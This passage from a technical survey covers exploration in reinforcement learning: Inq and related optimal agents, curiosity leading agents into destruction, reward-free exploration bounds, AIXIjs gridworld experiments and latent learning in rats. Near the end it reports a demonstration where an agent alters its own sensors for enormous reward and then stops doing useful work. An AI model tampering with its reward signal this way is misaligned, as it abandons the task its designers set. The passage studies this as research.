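where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The caps ensure that the probabilities of all the expeditions together never exceed 1.

Inq has to draw an expedition again at each step to continue it. For a two-step expedition, the probability of drawing it at any step is capped at 1/12, so the chance of drawing it at both steps is at most 1/144. For a ten-step expedition, the chance of drawing it at all ten steps is less than one in 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but if an agent kept getting locked into long expeditions, the value of its policy would repeatedly collapse.

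Their proof relies on Inq having only a finite amount of information to gain, because its prior has finite entropy. They ensure this by making the prior's weights fall slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. If the expected information gain from some expedition did not go to zero, Inq would complete that expedition infinitely often and collect more information than its prior allows. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since the expeditions are the most informative plans of their length, Inq's predictions about all other plans of that length become accurate too, so it can pick the best one.

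The theorem requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting, so that the agent doesn't look ever further ahead over time. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could meet the standard. No computable policy can meet it in the class of all computable environments. Inq is uncomputable for that class, though it can run on smaller ones.

### Exploring until something breaks

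Thorough exploration can destroy an agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer seriously harm itself. They don't call a chess program incapacitated, because it never had the ability to seriously harm itself.

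The proof relies on the fact that a reward that has been constant so far may still change. Suppose an agent has always received a reward of 0.5 and has tried some risky sequence of actions 50 times without benefit. Some computable environment matches this history but gives a reward of 1 forever after the 51st attempt. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore that one, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after each further failure, so the agent repeats the sequence infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 300 attempts is below 5%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

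This argument relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. An agent that receives a constant reward of 1 has nothing better to look for and could safely stop exploring, but BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent would keep trying everything even with that reward. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, guaranteeing only that the event happens or that opportunities for it stop arising with any steady frequency.

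The result seems to conflict with what Orseau and colleagues found, that the KL agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. A trap with nothing to observe ends all learning, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to avoid it. But each of Inq's expeditions is valued only for the information gained within its m steps, which gives Inq no reason to avoid entering a trap on the last step.

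The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, its probability that action 1 will never give one is 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sticks to action 0.

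From then on, the agent's reward is a constant 0.5, and the remaining probability of 1/103 never changes. Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something.

Mentee is an agent proposed as a compromise, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. It decides when to hand over control based on how much information it expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trustworthy, because Mentee is only as safe as the actions its mentor takes. Mentee may never learn the effects of actions the mentor never takes, which is intended when those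 actions are dangerous, such as jumping from a roof.

### The alarm that may never ring

Information gain is one of many intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes from its own experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether an agent that maximises such a reward perfectly also gathers the best evidence available. They say that policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a procedure that sees only A's history, and may use random numbers, can generate histories with the same probabilities as B's. The match must reach any desired accuracy in every possible environment, given enough time. A explores strictly better than B if this holds and no such procedure can generate A's histories from B's.

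Their test case is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to "inspection" or "play" mode. In inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. In play mode, the agent doesn't get this answer, and the display keeps running, with random colours and with digits that respond to the agent's buttons. The agent knows exactly how the display works and can hear the alarm in both modes.

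Inspection is strictly better by this criterion. An agent that inspected can simulate the display, whose rules it knows, and copy the alarm signal from its own history. An agent that played cannot recover the answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring. In the worst case, the agent can do no better than guess.

How much this matters depends on whether one cares about the worst case. Viteri and colleagues' prior assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, and halves the probability of ringing with each further tick of delay. After ten silent ticks, an agent that has this prior and plays instead of inspecting assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm still ringing. For a Bayesian who trusts the prior, skipping inspection mostly delays the answer.

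Several well-known intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play:

- A count-based bonus, which pays more for observations the agent has seen less often, makes every best policy skip inspection whenever it is added up over 64 steps or more. The live display supplies more variety than a blank one.
- The Shannon and Square rewards favour play at every discount factor, because the display is a permanent source of noise.
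- Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence a future observation, favours play because the digits respond to the buttons.

Rewards based on changes in the posterior all favour inspection here at every discount factor, but they do not all favour the same action in another example. An agent faces sixteen equally likely environments, which differ in four hidden bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The table compares the total undiscounted reward under four ways of scoring a change in belief.

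| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier (squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (sizes of the changes) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and Absolute rewards depend on how much the agent's beliefs change, and three small changes can add up to a larger reward than one large change. An agent that maximises either reward therefore chooses to learn less. Expected information gain avoids this problem because its total depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and at the end. The same is true of the Brier reward, which uses a different measure of uncertainty.

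Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that has finitely many actions and observations and gives a positive prior probability to each of finitely many environments. They prove that if a reward's expected total equals the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the posterior, every strict improvement in exploration increases that total. Information gain and the Brier reward both meet this condition. If some policy explores at least as well as every other, the policies that maximise the expected total reward are exactly those that explore this well.

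The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many environments. On the alarm machine, the undiscounted information gain is 2 bits for every policy, because the uncertainty of an agent that plays also shrinks to zero on average. Inspecting and playing are therefore equally good. With any discount factor below 1, inspecting is better because it provides information sooner.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any class of environments, by adding up the errors an agent would make in reproducing other policies' histories. But no algorithm can compute such a score in general, and even an agent that achieves the maximum score may leave a lot unknown. In one of their examples, the agent uses its first action to choose which of two hidden bits to see. Every later observation is 0, so it never learns the other bit.

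## Exploring first and receiving the reward function later

A knowledge-seeking agent explores because learning is its goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a more practical reason to explore without reward, which is that somebody may supply a reward function later. By then, the agent should know its environment well enough to pursue the new reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until a system behaves as they want, and that collecting new data after each adjustment is wasteful. They also calculate how much experience an agent needs, which the convergence theorems for AIXI and its relatives mostly leave open.

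### States, actions and restarts

The setting is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. The agent sees the state directly, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and the step. An episode lasts H steps (the horizon), and then the environment resets. P_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s at step h. A reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of state, action and step, so the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and H. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible.

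The protocol has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records its states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. With high probability, the same data must suffice for every reward function, including one that an adversary designs after seeing the data.

### An invented reward for every state

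The algorithm of Jin and colleagues gives the agent invented rewards to maximise. For each state s and step h, it defines a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's value under this reward is the probability that it reaches s at step h, so any standard learning algorithm that maximises the reward learns how to get there. Jin and colleagues run an existing algorithm, EULER, for a fixed number of episodes and keep the policy from each episode. They then change these policies so that the agent picks its action at random once it reaches s at step h, because the data must cover all the actions.

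With 100 states and a horizon of 10, this produces 1,000 sets of policies. The agent pools them, draws one policy at random for each further episode, and records what happens. It then estimates P_h(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s at step h leads to s′, by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times the agent took action a in that state at that step.

When the reward function arrives, the agent plans backwards from the last step. At that step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. At each earlier step, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated average value of the next state. If the data give an estimate of every policy's value that is within ε of the true value, the resulting policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the estimate can be ε too high for the chosen policy and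 ε too low for the best.

### States the agent can ignore

No algorithm can collect much data about a state that is almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their five-state example, the best policy reaches one state once in a million episodes and no policy can reach another, so both are insignificant at δ = 1/100,000.

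The agent can ignore such states because they hardly affect the value of any policy. A visit to an insignificant state changes the total reward by at most H and happens with a probability below δ. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, so all the insignificant states together change a policy's value by less than SH × δ × H. The algorithm sets δ to ε/(2SH²), which limits the change to ε/2. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 and ε = 1, the agent can ignore any state that it would reach in fewer than one in 20,000 episodes even when trying to reach it.

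Jin and colleagues prove that the data-collecting mixture takes each action in each significant state with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability that any policy could achieve. With four actions in the same example, that fraction is 1/8,000. States that are harder to reach can therefore appear proportionally less often in the data.

### The number of episodes

Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, plus a term that matters less as ε gets smaller. The bounds in this section leave out constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. An agent that knows the reward function from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² if the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

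Later work closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) reduced the sufficient number to H³S²A/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) then proved that this number is optimal when transition probabilities can change from step to step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives H³SA/ε² as the optimal rate for the same setting with a known reward.

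Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by a factor of S. With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 and ε = 1, the formulas give 400,000 episodes if the agent knows the reward and 40 million if it must prepare for any reward. The formulas leave out constants, so only the ratio means much. Both figures are also for the hardest environments of that size, so the increase is at most about a hundredfold and may be much smaller in a particular case.

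### Why preparing for every reward costs more

The extra factor comes from the number of places an action can lead to. Suppose an action takes the agent to one of 100 rooms, each with probability 1%. If the agent knows that rooms 1 to 50 give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, it has to estimate only one number, the probability of landing in the first 50 rooms. After 64 tries, its estimate is off by about 0.05 on average.

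If the reward function arrives afterwards, an adversary can put the reward in exactly the rooms the agent has never seen, of which there are about 53 after 64 tries. In the agent's data, the action then never earns the reward, although it actually does so 53% of the time. To bring the average error down to 0.05 for whichever set of rooms is least favourable, the agent needs about 6,300 tries, roughly 100 times as many.

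Jin and colleagues base their lower bound on a similar construction. A single state leads to many end states with almost equal probabilities, and a suitable reward function can make any small difference between these probabilities matter. They place about S such states at the ends of a branching path that the agent already knows. A later reward function can require going to any one of them, so the agent has to learn the probabilities at all of them, which gives the second factor of S. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait before it sets out and let the probabilities depend on the time. A reward function can then also require leaving at a particular time, so the agent has to learn the probabilities separately for about H different times.

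An agent that knows its reward can avoid much of this work. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that such an agent can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward instead of learning every transition equally precisely.

Learning the reward function is a much smaller task than learning the transition probabilities. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) point out in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that with S states and A actions, a reward function has about SA unknowns, while the transition probabilities have about S²A. With 100 states and four actions, that is 400 unknowns compared with 40,000 at each step. Jin and colleagues add that an agent already has to visit every significant state and try every action there many times, which would also reveal the rewards.

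Estimating rewards takes noticeably more episodes when there are many tasks and the agent sees only noisy samples of each task's reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of episodes must then grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

### One reward function that the agent cannot see

The extra factor of S might come from exploring without a reward signal, or from having to prepare for every possible reward function. Jin and colleagues left this open, asking whether an agent could avoid the factor if there were only one reward function, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

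Zhang and colleagues needed about H⁵SA/ε² episodes for a single hidden reward function. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced this to H³SA/ε², the same as for a known reward, in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their result also covers many hidden reward functions at once, if their number is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Exploring without a reward signal therefore need not take more episodes in the worst case. The extra factor of S comes from requiring a guarantee for every possible reward function.

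So far, this equality holds only for very accurate policies. The bound of Li and colleagues has a second term, S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, which Ridel and Cohen reduced to S²AH⁴/ε. In the example with 100 states, four actions and a horizon of 10, the second term is the larger one until ε falls below about 10⁻¹¹ in the original bound and 0.001 in the improved one. At ε = 1, the improved bound for one hidden reward function is about 400 million episodes, more than the 40 million that Ménard and colleagues need for all reward functions. At moderate accuracy, the best guarantee therefore still includes the factor of S.

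Zhang and colleagues obtained their result with a version of Q-learning, called UCBZero, that explores as if every reward were 0. Ordinary Q-learning learns nothing from such a reward if its table starts at 0. UCBZero starts every entry at H, the highest possible total, and puts a bonus in place of the reward:

new entry = (1 − α) · (old entry) + α · (highest entry in the next state + bonus).

Here α is the learning rate, and the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step. Since the reward is 0, the true value of every entry is also 0, so any value left in the table reflects how much the agent still has to learn. The agent always takes the action with the highest entry, which leads it towards states it has rarely visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining entries bound the error in the agent's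 later value estimates for each task. Q-learning can therefore keep learning under a constant reward if something else, here the bonus, drives the updates.

Zhang and colleagues derived UCBZero from a version of Q-learning that receives the reward throughout. With a single task, the two algorithms have the same guarantee. They conclude that exploiting a known reward may not speed up learning at all. It may be necessary only if the agent also has to earn reward while it learns.

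### Exploring where the possible error is largest

Running a separate search for every state and step wastes data. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replace these searches with one measure of what the agent might still get wrong. For each state, action and step, their algorithm RF-UCRL computes an upper limit E on the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward function. Without discounting, it is

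E_h(s, a) = (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · max E_{h+1}(s′, b),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, the maximum over the next actions b, P̂ is the estimated transition probability, and β grows slowly with the number of visits n. The algorithm also caps E at H − h, the most reward that can still follow. The first term is the uncertainty about where this action leads, and the second is the uncertainty that the agent expects to meet afterwards. The agent follows the actions with the highest E and stops when E is at most ε/2 for every action at the start. It therefore decides from its own data when it has explored enough. The number of episodes it needs is about H⁴S²A/ε² at high accuracy.

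The formula contains no reward, so the agent behaves the same whether its actual reward is constant, variable or absent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the algorithm closely resembles one that Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proposed in 1994 for learning a good policy for a single reward function.

Another test of RF-UCRL used a chain of 31 states, with the only reward at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the middle, has 20 steps, and moves in the wrong direction 10% of the time. An agent that moved at random did not reach either end. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain without seeing the reward. When it later received the reward function, its estimate of the best achievable value was almost as accurate as that of an agent that could sample any state at will. A similar algorithm that did see the reward explored mainly the right-hand side, and the error in its estimate fell fastest.

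Two later algorithms changed the exploration bonus. Ménard and colleagues found that a bonus proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of visits, improves the guarantee by a factor of H over the usual 1/√n. After 100 visits, such a bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its initial size instead of a tenth. Ridel and Cohen run a single learning algorithm with an invented reward that changes after every episode. The reward for each combination of state, action and step is 1/(c + n), where c is a constant, so rarely visited combinations have the highest reward. Each episode then helps with all of these targets at once.

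### Environments with too many states to count

If the state is a camera image, S is so large that a bound containing S² is useless. One remedy is to assume a linear Markov decision process. The agent is given d numbers, called features, that describe each pair of state and action, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of these features. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes of reward-free exploration are then enough, however many states there are.

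Wagenmaker and colleagues lowered this to d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that an agent needs at least about d²H²/ε² episodes even if it knows the reward function in advance. Apart from powers of H, learning without the reward is therefore no harder in this class. This is because the task with a known reward becomes harder. In the worst linear environments, the agent has to learn about all d features to find a good policy for even one reward function, so it can't save effort by concentrating on the rewarding parts. An environment with a table of states is a special case with d = SA, but it isn't among the hardest linear environments, and learning without the reward still takes the extra factor of S there.

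Wang and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that the values of actions under the best policy are linear in the features but the transitions need not be. In deterministic environments of this kind, an agent that sees its reward needs a number of episodes polynomial in d and H, but one that explores without reward may need exponentially many. The problem becomes manageable again if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

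*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents reward-free exploration as a prominent line of current work. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theory to kernel models, which can represent more complicated functions than linear models can. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) studies many agents that explore in parallel and pool their data after each round. Its algorithm learns the transitions in H rounds, where H is the horizon, with a number of agents that grows only polynomially. In one difficult environment with a rare reward, the widely used algorithm A3C needs about 2^H rounds to find any reward, or about a million when H is 20.

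### Differences from the Bayesian theory

These learners have no prior or posterior. They count transitions and calculate how wrong the resulting estimates could be. Their guarantees hold with high probability in every environment of a given size, whereas the error limit for a Bayesian mixture depends on the prior weight of the true environment. A good prior can save a lot of data. The robot with only two hypotheses about its switch needs a few presses, while a learner that assumes nothing about the transitions has to estimate each one separately.

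A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate along the history it produces, whereas reward-free exploration guarantees accurate values for every policy, including those the agent has never followed from start to finish. This works because the algorithm makes the agent visit every state that could matter.

This relies on the strong assumptions that the agent recognises which state it is in, knows how many states and actions there are, and returns to the start after H steps. AIXI sees only percepts and never restarts. Restarts make traps harmless, because an agent stuck in a state it cannot leave returns to the start when the episode ends. Without restarts, thorough exploration can destroy the agent, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed for asymptotically optimal agents. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that researchers after Fiechter saw the "restart button" as a limitation and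 looked for guarantees that didn't need it.

These agents explore because a designer told them to, while a Bayesian reward maximiser whose reward is a known constant has no reason to explore. Suppose instead that it knows the first 1,000 episodes give no reward and an unknown reward function takes effect afterwards. Exploring during those episodes would lose it no reward, and by Good's theorem could raise its expected later reward but not lower it. The agent would therefore explore wherever it expected the information to be useful under the reward functions it considered likely.

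## Gridworld simulations of universal agents

No computer can run AIXI, but a Bayesian agent with a small hypothesis class can run on a laptop. A simulation can record both the agent's posterior and its actions. Aslanides and colleagues tested several such agents in small mazes with AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs in a web browser.

### The maze and its hidden dispenser

The standard maze has 10 × 10 tiles. Some are walls, most are empty, and one holds a reward dispenser. The agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it moves to a neighbouring tile or stays where it is, and then observes four bits, which show whether there is a wall to its left, to its right, above it or below it. The agent loses 1 point for each step on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. On the dispenser, it receives 100 points with probability 0.75.

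The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only through its reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the master's thesis that documents the software, specifies that the dispenser returns −1, the same as an empty tile, when it doesn't give its larger reward. An agent that avoids the walls therefore receives a constant reward of −1 until it first gets the larger one.

The experiments used two hypothesis classes. In the location class, the agent knows where the walls are and that there is one dispenser, which gives a reward 75% of the time, but not which tile the dispenser is on. In the layout class, the agent also has to learn where the walls are, how many dispensers there are, and how often each one gives a reward. Listing every possible layout is impractical, since even a 6 × 6 grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion layouts, so the software tracks the agent's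 beliefs about each tile separately.

Each agent ran 50 times with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.99. It chose its actions by simulating 600 possible futures, each six steps long.

### What an unpaid visit reveals

Every hypothesis in the location class predicts the same walls, so the observations cancel out of the update and only the reward can change the posterior. In a class where the reward is constant and known, only the observations can change the posterior.

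Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 100 tiles. (The real class is slightly smaller, because a wall can't hold the dispenser.) The agent steps on one tile and receives −1. If the dispenser were there, this would happen with probability 0.25, and otherwise it is certain. The probability that the tile holds the dispenser therefore falls from 0.01 to

0.01 × 0.25 / (0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0025.

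A second unrewarded visit lowers the tile's probability to 0.0006, and a third lowers it to 0.00016. The lost probability goes to the other tiles. Once the agent has stepped on half of the tiles exactly once each and received −1 every time, the unvisited half has 80% of the probability.

The agent learns little from each such visit. It starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the first unpaid visit removes about 0.006 bits. A payout would remove all the uncertainty. Before that first visit, the agent expects to gain 0.056 bits of information, nearly all of it from the 0.75% chance of a payout.

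The same lack of reward is weaker evidence in the layout class, because the agent doesn't know how often a dispenser gives reward. After n visits to a tile without reward, the agent assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to a reward on the next visit. Three such visits lower this probability only from 1/2 to 1/5.

An agent can learn from a constant reward and still not act on what it learns. The minimum description length (MDL) agent acts as if the simplest hypothesis it has not ruled out were true. The hypotheses in the location class are about equally complex, so Aslanides ranked them by tile, beginning with the corner where the agent starts. The agent stayed in that corner for the entire simulation, waiting for a higher reward but receiving a constant −1. Its posterior was correct throughout, and each step cut the weight of its favoured hypothesis to a quarter, relative to the others. After 200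 steps, the usual length of a run, the weight is below 10⁻¹²⁰ but not zero, so the agent never leaves.

When Aslanides made the dispenser give reward on every visit, one visit without reward was enough to rule out a tile as its location. The MDL agent then searched the maze tile by tile and collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal reward maximiser, because the dispenser was close to the start.

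### How the agents explored

The reward maximiser largely stopped exploring at about step 150 with both classes. In the location class, the agent knows for certain where the dispenser is after the first payout, and it stays there. In the layout class, a payout on one tile gives no information about the others, so the agent sometimes left the dispenser to look for a better one and explored more of the maze as a result. Aslanides's thesis reports a lower average reward with the layout class, but the later paper by Aslanides and colleagues reports a higher one.

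The KL agent maximizes information gain rather than the dispenser's reward. In one run with the layout class, it found the dispenser by step 36, kept exploring, and had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was usually faster in the thesis. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles that each knowledge-seeking agent had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

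| Agent | Layout class | Location class |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

All three agents explored less in the location class, because the first payout ends their uncertainty. After that, the KL agent can gain no information from any action, so all its actions have equal value. The software breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders and sometimes reaches new tiles. The Shannon and Square agents seek improbable percepts, so they stay on the dispenser, which is now the only unpredictable thing in the maze.

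After the first payout, the reward maximiser and the three knowledge-seekers therefore all assign probability 1 to the same hypothesis. The reward maximiser stays to collect more reward, and the Shannon and Square agents stay because of the noise, while the KL agent leaves. An observer could not infer the agents' beliefs from their movements alone.

Another test placed a tile that produces random percepts next to the starting position. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring to watch it, while the KL agent ignored it and explored normally. The gap between Shannon and Square in the layout class probably has a more technical cause. The planner requires an upper limit on utility, but the Shannon agent's utility has none, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily.

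In the location class, Thompson sampling earned less than the reward maximiser, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50. The agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. It walks to the tile where that hypothesis places the dispenser and waits there until it draws again, which usually wastes time. If that tile is more than six steps away, the payout is beyond the planner's horizon and the agent does nothing useful.

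Q-learning did even worse. Aslanides initialized every entry in its table to 100, to encourage exploration, and made it act at random 5% of the time. Its average reward was still negative after 200 steps because it rarely found the dispenser. It also treated the four wall bits as its state, so it confused tiles with similar surroundings.

### Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Thompson sampling with Inq and BayesExp, two agents that seek information as well as reward. The mazes measured 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles, and one dispenser gave 1 point with probability 0.75. The number of runs, discount factor and planner settings were the same as in the earlier experiments.

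Catt describes a version of Inq whose information-gathering expeditions last at most six steps. The caps on their probabilities then add up to 6/7, so Inq takes the reward-maximising action with probability at least 1/7, however much it could learn.

The three agents earned similar rewards in the small maze. In the large one, Inq and BayesExp again performed about equally, and Inq outperformed Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling more often draws a hypothesis that places the dispenser out of the planner's reach, and then moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new tiles. This advantage may be specific to mazes, where exploring well mostly means visiting new places.

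Exploration looks less attractive when it is dangerous. In later experiments, Cohen and colleagues made each tile a trap with probability 0.2. A trap holds the agent and gives it a reward of −30 at every step from then on. An agent that enters ten unknown tiles has only an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. In 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they entered a trap.

Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, earned more reward than all three, and more than the mentor did alone. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps.

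### Small classes and short plans

These simulations show clearly that an agent's beliefs and behaviour can diverge, but they are a poor guide to what AIXI would do. The location class has at most 100 hypotheses, one of which is always true. A single reward can therefore remove all of the agent's uncertainty, which never happens to AIXI.

The agent also plans only six steps ahead, far fewer than the theory requires. At a discount factor of 0.99, those steps carry only about 6% of the total weight of future rewards. There are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions, but the agent simulates just 600 futures, so its choices are partly random. Many of these simulations are wasted on loops, such as moving left and then right, because the planner doesn't detect that they lead back to the same tile.

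One result suggests that these shortcuts affect how the agents perform. In the location class, the Shannon and Square agents earned more reward than the reward maximiser, although they had the same prior and were not trying to earn reward. With exact planning, no agent with the same beliefs should expect to earn more than the reward maximiser. Aslanides increased the reward maximiser's planner from 600 simulated futures to 2,000, got a similar result, and left it unexplained. The planner may therefore be part of the reason the simulated reward maximiser stops exploring.

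### A test with a constant reward

None of these experiments fixed the reward from the start, but it became constant in some of them. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, a special tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶. The agent searches for the dispenser until it is within six steps of this tile, then goes straight to the tile. Aslanides writes that "every action is bliss" afterwards, and the agent stops doing anything useful. He does not report what happens to its posterior.

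Another demonstration gives the agent a dogmatic prior, under which the neighbouring tiles are very probably traps that take away 5 points per step forever. The agent stays in its corner at −1 per step and never finds out that the maze has no traps. Its reward and its observations are both constant, as they are for an agent caught in a trap, so neither case shows how a constant reward affects learning when the agent can still observe something new.

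A small change to the maze would test this directly. Every step would give a reward of 0, including bumps into walls, and every hypothesis would predict this. The agent would know that its starting tile is empty, and would give each of the other 99 tiles a probability of one half of being a wall. It would then start with 99 bits of uncertainty and lose exactly 1 bit whenever it saw a new tile. (The location class would not work here, because its hypotheses differ only in their rewards.)

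The test would run the same reward maximiser with three ways of breaking ties and record the entropy of its posterior after each step. The theory predicts these results:

- An agent that always takes the first action on a list beginning with "left" bumps into the edge of the maze forever. It sees the two tiles next to its corner, and its uncertainty stays at 97 bits.
- An agent that breaks ties at random wanders through the maze. Its uncertainty keeps falling until it has seen everything within reach, but slowly.
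- An agent that breaks ties by expected information gain behaves like the KL agent and learns much faster.

As a control, each agent would have a copy that has no reward channel but receives the same actions and observations. The copy's posterior should match the original's at every step.

AIXIjs would need two adjustments. The planner divides its estimates by the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which would be zero with a constant reward, so the tester would have to declare a wider range. For the layout class, the software measures uncertainty only through each tile's probability of being a dispenser, and it would have to measure uncertainty about walls instead.

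A second version could test a reward that has been constant so far but might change. The maze would still contain no dispenser, but the agent would start with 101 equally likely hypotheses, one for a dispenser on each of the 100 tiles and one for no dispenser. After one visit to every tile without a reward, the probability of "no dispenser" would rise from 1% to 4%, and after five visits to each it would reach 91%. A reward maximiser with exact planning should keep searching even then, because searching cannot reduce its reward.

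## Experiments with animals and neural networks

A programmer can print a simulated agent's posterior after every step, but psychologists have to infer what an animal has learned from what it does, and an animal with nothing to gain may not use what it knows. They usually withhold reward for a while, introduce it later, and see whether performance jumps. If the animal soon does as well as others that were rewarded from the start, it must have learned something useful beforehand. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this earlier learning latent learning.

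### Rats in a maze without food

H. C. Blodgett published an experiment of this kind in 1929. In the best-known version, published in 1930, Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of hungry rats in a difficult maze. Ormrod (2008) describes the design in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*. One group found food every time it completed the maze, a second never found food, and a third found food only from day 11 on. Tolman and Honzik measured the average number of wrong turns each group made per day.

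The experiment lasted 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary. The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors, while the never-fed rats improved only a little. The late-fed rats improved dramatically on day 12. Ormrod adds that they overtook the always-fed rats.

In a University of Central Florida textbook's account, which uses trials instead of days, the food first appeared on trial 11, so the late-fed rats had found food only once before their errors dropped. Basic Q-learning could not improve so quickly from a table of zeros. If the correct route had ten junctions, the first rewarded run would change only the entry for the last turn, the second would change the last two, and the food would not affect the choice at the first junction until the tenth run. Some versions of Q-learning pass a reward back along the whole run at once, but they also credit any wrong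 turns the rat made on the way.

### Were the rats really unrewarded?

The never-fed rats also improved slightly. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, points out that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. That reward was not constant, because a rat that took fewer wrong turns received it sooner.

Suppose a rat's reward is 0.1 for leaving the maze and 1 for food, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the first of ten junctions, the correct turn has a value of 0.039, and a turn that adds a detour of two steps has a value of 0.031. With food at the end, the values would be 0.39 and 0.31. The correct turn therefore has the higher value even without food, though the difference is a tenth as large. The rat could have learned the route from this weak reward but made little effort to follow it until food increased the reward.

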